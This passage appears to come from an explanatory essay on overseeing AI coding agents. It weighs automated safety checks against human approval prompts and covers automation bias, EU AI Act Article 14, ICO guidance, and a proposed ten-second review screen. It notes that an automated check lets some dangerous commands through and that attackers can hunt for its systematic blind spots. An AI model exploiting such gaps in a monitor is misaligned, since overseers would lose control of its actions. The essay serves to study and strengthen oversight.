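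The proposal still gives people a role. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Brandwine wants people to remain accountable for what their agents do, even if nobody approved each step. At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do.

### The case against

An automated check shifts the programmer's trust from one AI to another, often one made by the same company. If the check misses 11% of dangerous requests, about one would get through every four or five afternoons in the example above, without him seeing it. He would let through nearly two an afternoon himself if he did no better than Anthropic's testers. The more serious worry is that the check's mistakes may follow a pattern. Careless people miss different things, but a flaw in widely used software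 affects everyone who uses it, and attackers can look for it.

Removing routine approvals also means reviewers no longer see ordinary cases. A programmer who sees only six unusual requests may no longer know what the agent normally does, and so may be less able to judge them. Bainbridge made this argument long ago about operators who must take over from a machine they no longer run. Clicking through 200 prompts arguably isn't much practice either. Setting aside time to work without the agent would probably preserve more skill than either arrangement, but the employer would lose productive hours.

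Accountability is harder to settle. Sterz and colleagues hold that responsibility requires knowledge, and the programmer knows nothing about a command that ran without him. He can still answer for choosing the agent and setting its permissions. Keeping him in the loop doesn't guarantee more accountability than that. Hembree reports that IBM has criticised such checks as "liability laundering", since a person can take the blame without having had real control. Hembree also points out that Amazon benefits commercially if customers stop checking every action, and the same is true of Anthropic.

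Like the other side, Mitchell and colleagues want software to handle checks that need no judgement, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. The main open question is whether people who stop approving routine requests can still judge the difficult ones. A company could test this by randomly assigning programmers to review either every request or only the risky ones, and after several months planting the same dangerous requests in both groups' work.

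Until someone runs that trial, the case for automating checks on routine commands is stronger than the case for keeping human ones, because human reviewers catch so little. The case for automation is much weaker for decisions such as grading or hiring, where software often can't establish the right answer and the people affected may have a legal right to human involvement.

### What the law asks

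Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in education, employment, credit and law enforcement. It would probably cover an AI that grades exams but not a coding agent fixing an ordinary bug. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

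The article also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers may reduce this duty to a notice. A notice would probably achieve no more than instructions did in earlier research. The organisation that uses the system also controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias.

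Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad approval doesn't prove automation bias, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's own 80% standard, yet an overseer might reasonably judge the process fair. Experts could check time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers will require it, given the cost.

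These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Standards bodies now have more time to finish the technical standards, which could still include more detail on how to test oversight.

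UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a recruiting manager who only glances at candidates whom software has marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, so the employer must provide extra safeguards. The ICO expects meaningful involvement for every candidate, not just the promising ones, which conflicts with the graders' wish to check only some of the tests.

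Neither Article 14 nor the ICO's guidance requires an organisation to test whether reviewers read what they approve. The ICO's audit guide *Human review* comes closest by suggesting, as an option, "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information, much like planted errors. Under the guide, organisations should also log reviewers' decisions and test the process on a sample.

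### A review that takes ten seconds

Suppose a coding agent needs approval to delete a folder, and the programmer will look at the request for ten seconds. The designer of the review has to make sure he uses that time on the one thing he is best placed to judge.

Software first sorts requests by how much harm they could do and whether the programmer could undo it. Listing files needs no approval, but he must approve requests to delete an only copy, send data outside the company or change a live service. Anthropic's check already uses similar facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes or whether code is about to go to a public destination. If 20 of the 200 requests reach the programmer, he needs 3 minutes and 20 seconds to review them. If both dangerous requests are among the 20, the share of dangerous requests he sees rises from 1% to 10%. But if the software lets a tenth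 of dangerous requests run without his approval, he can't catch more than 90% of them, however good the approval screen is.

The screen then shows the one claim that matters: "interview-notes.docx will be deleted and has no other copy." Fixed rules, not the agent, choose this claim. Beside it, already open, is a list of the folder's contents taken directly from the file system. The agent's reason for the deletion comes last.

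The overseer decides what should happen to the file, a judgement only he can make, instead of approving the command. He can choose "keep", "delete" or "not sure" with one click. If he chooses "not sure", the software moves the file to a holding area for a week and the agent carries on. A colleague has to look only when an action can't be delayed or undone, so doubtful cases don't pile up for a supervisor.

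| Element | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software sorts requests by stakes and reversibility | Tested in part | An automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did; no known test of how well people judge what remains |
| One claim to check | Untested | Highlighted paths that exposed errors helped people in hard mazes |
| Evidence that doesn't come from the agent | Tested | Links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers to factual questions |
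| One small judgement | Tested only elsewhere | Required responses helped students in the short term; similar questions about AI plans brought no reliable gain |
| An easy way to express doubt | Untested | None |

Nobody has tested the whole combination, and its parts could interfere with each other. The programmer might learn to click "delete" as automatically as he now clicks "approve". To find out, his employer could plant requests to delete backed-up files that he plainly needs, and compare how many he catches on the new screen and on the old one.

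A ten-second review is enough only when a single fact settles the decision. In that time, a reviewer can't work out what a long script does or spot a silent defect of the kind that took participants more than ten minutes to find and fix. For changes like these, the employer would have to set aside enough time to review them, run them first in a copy where they can do no harm, or stop the agent from making them.
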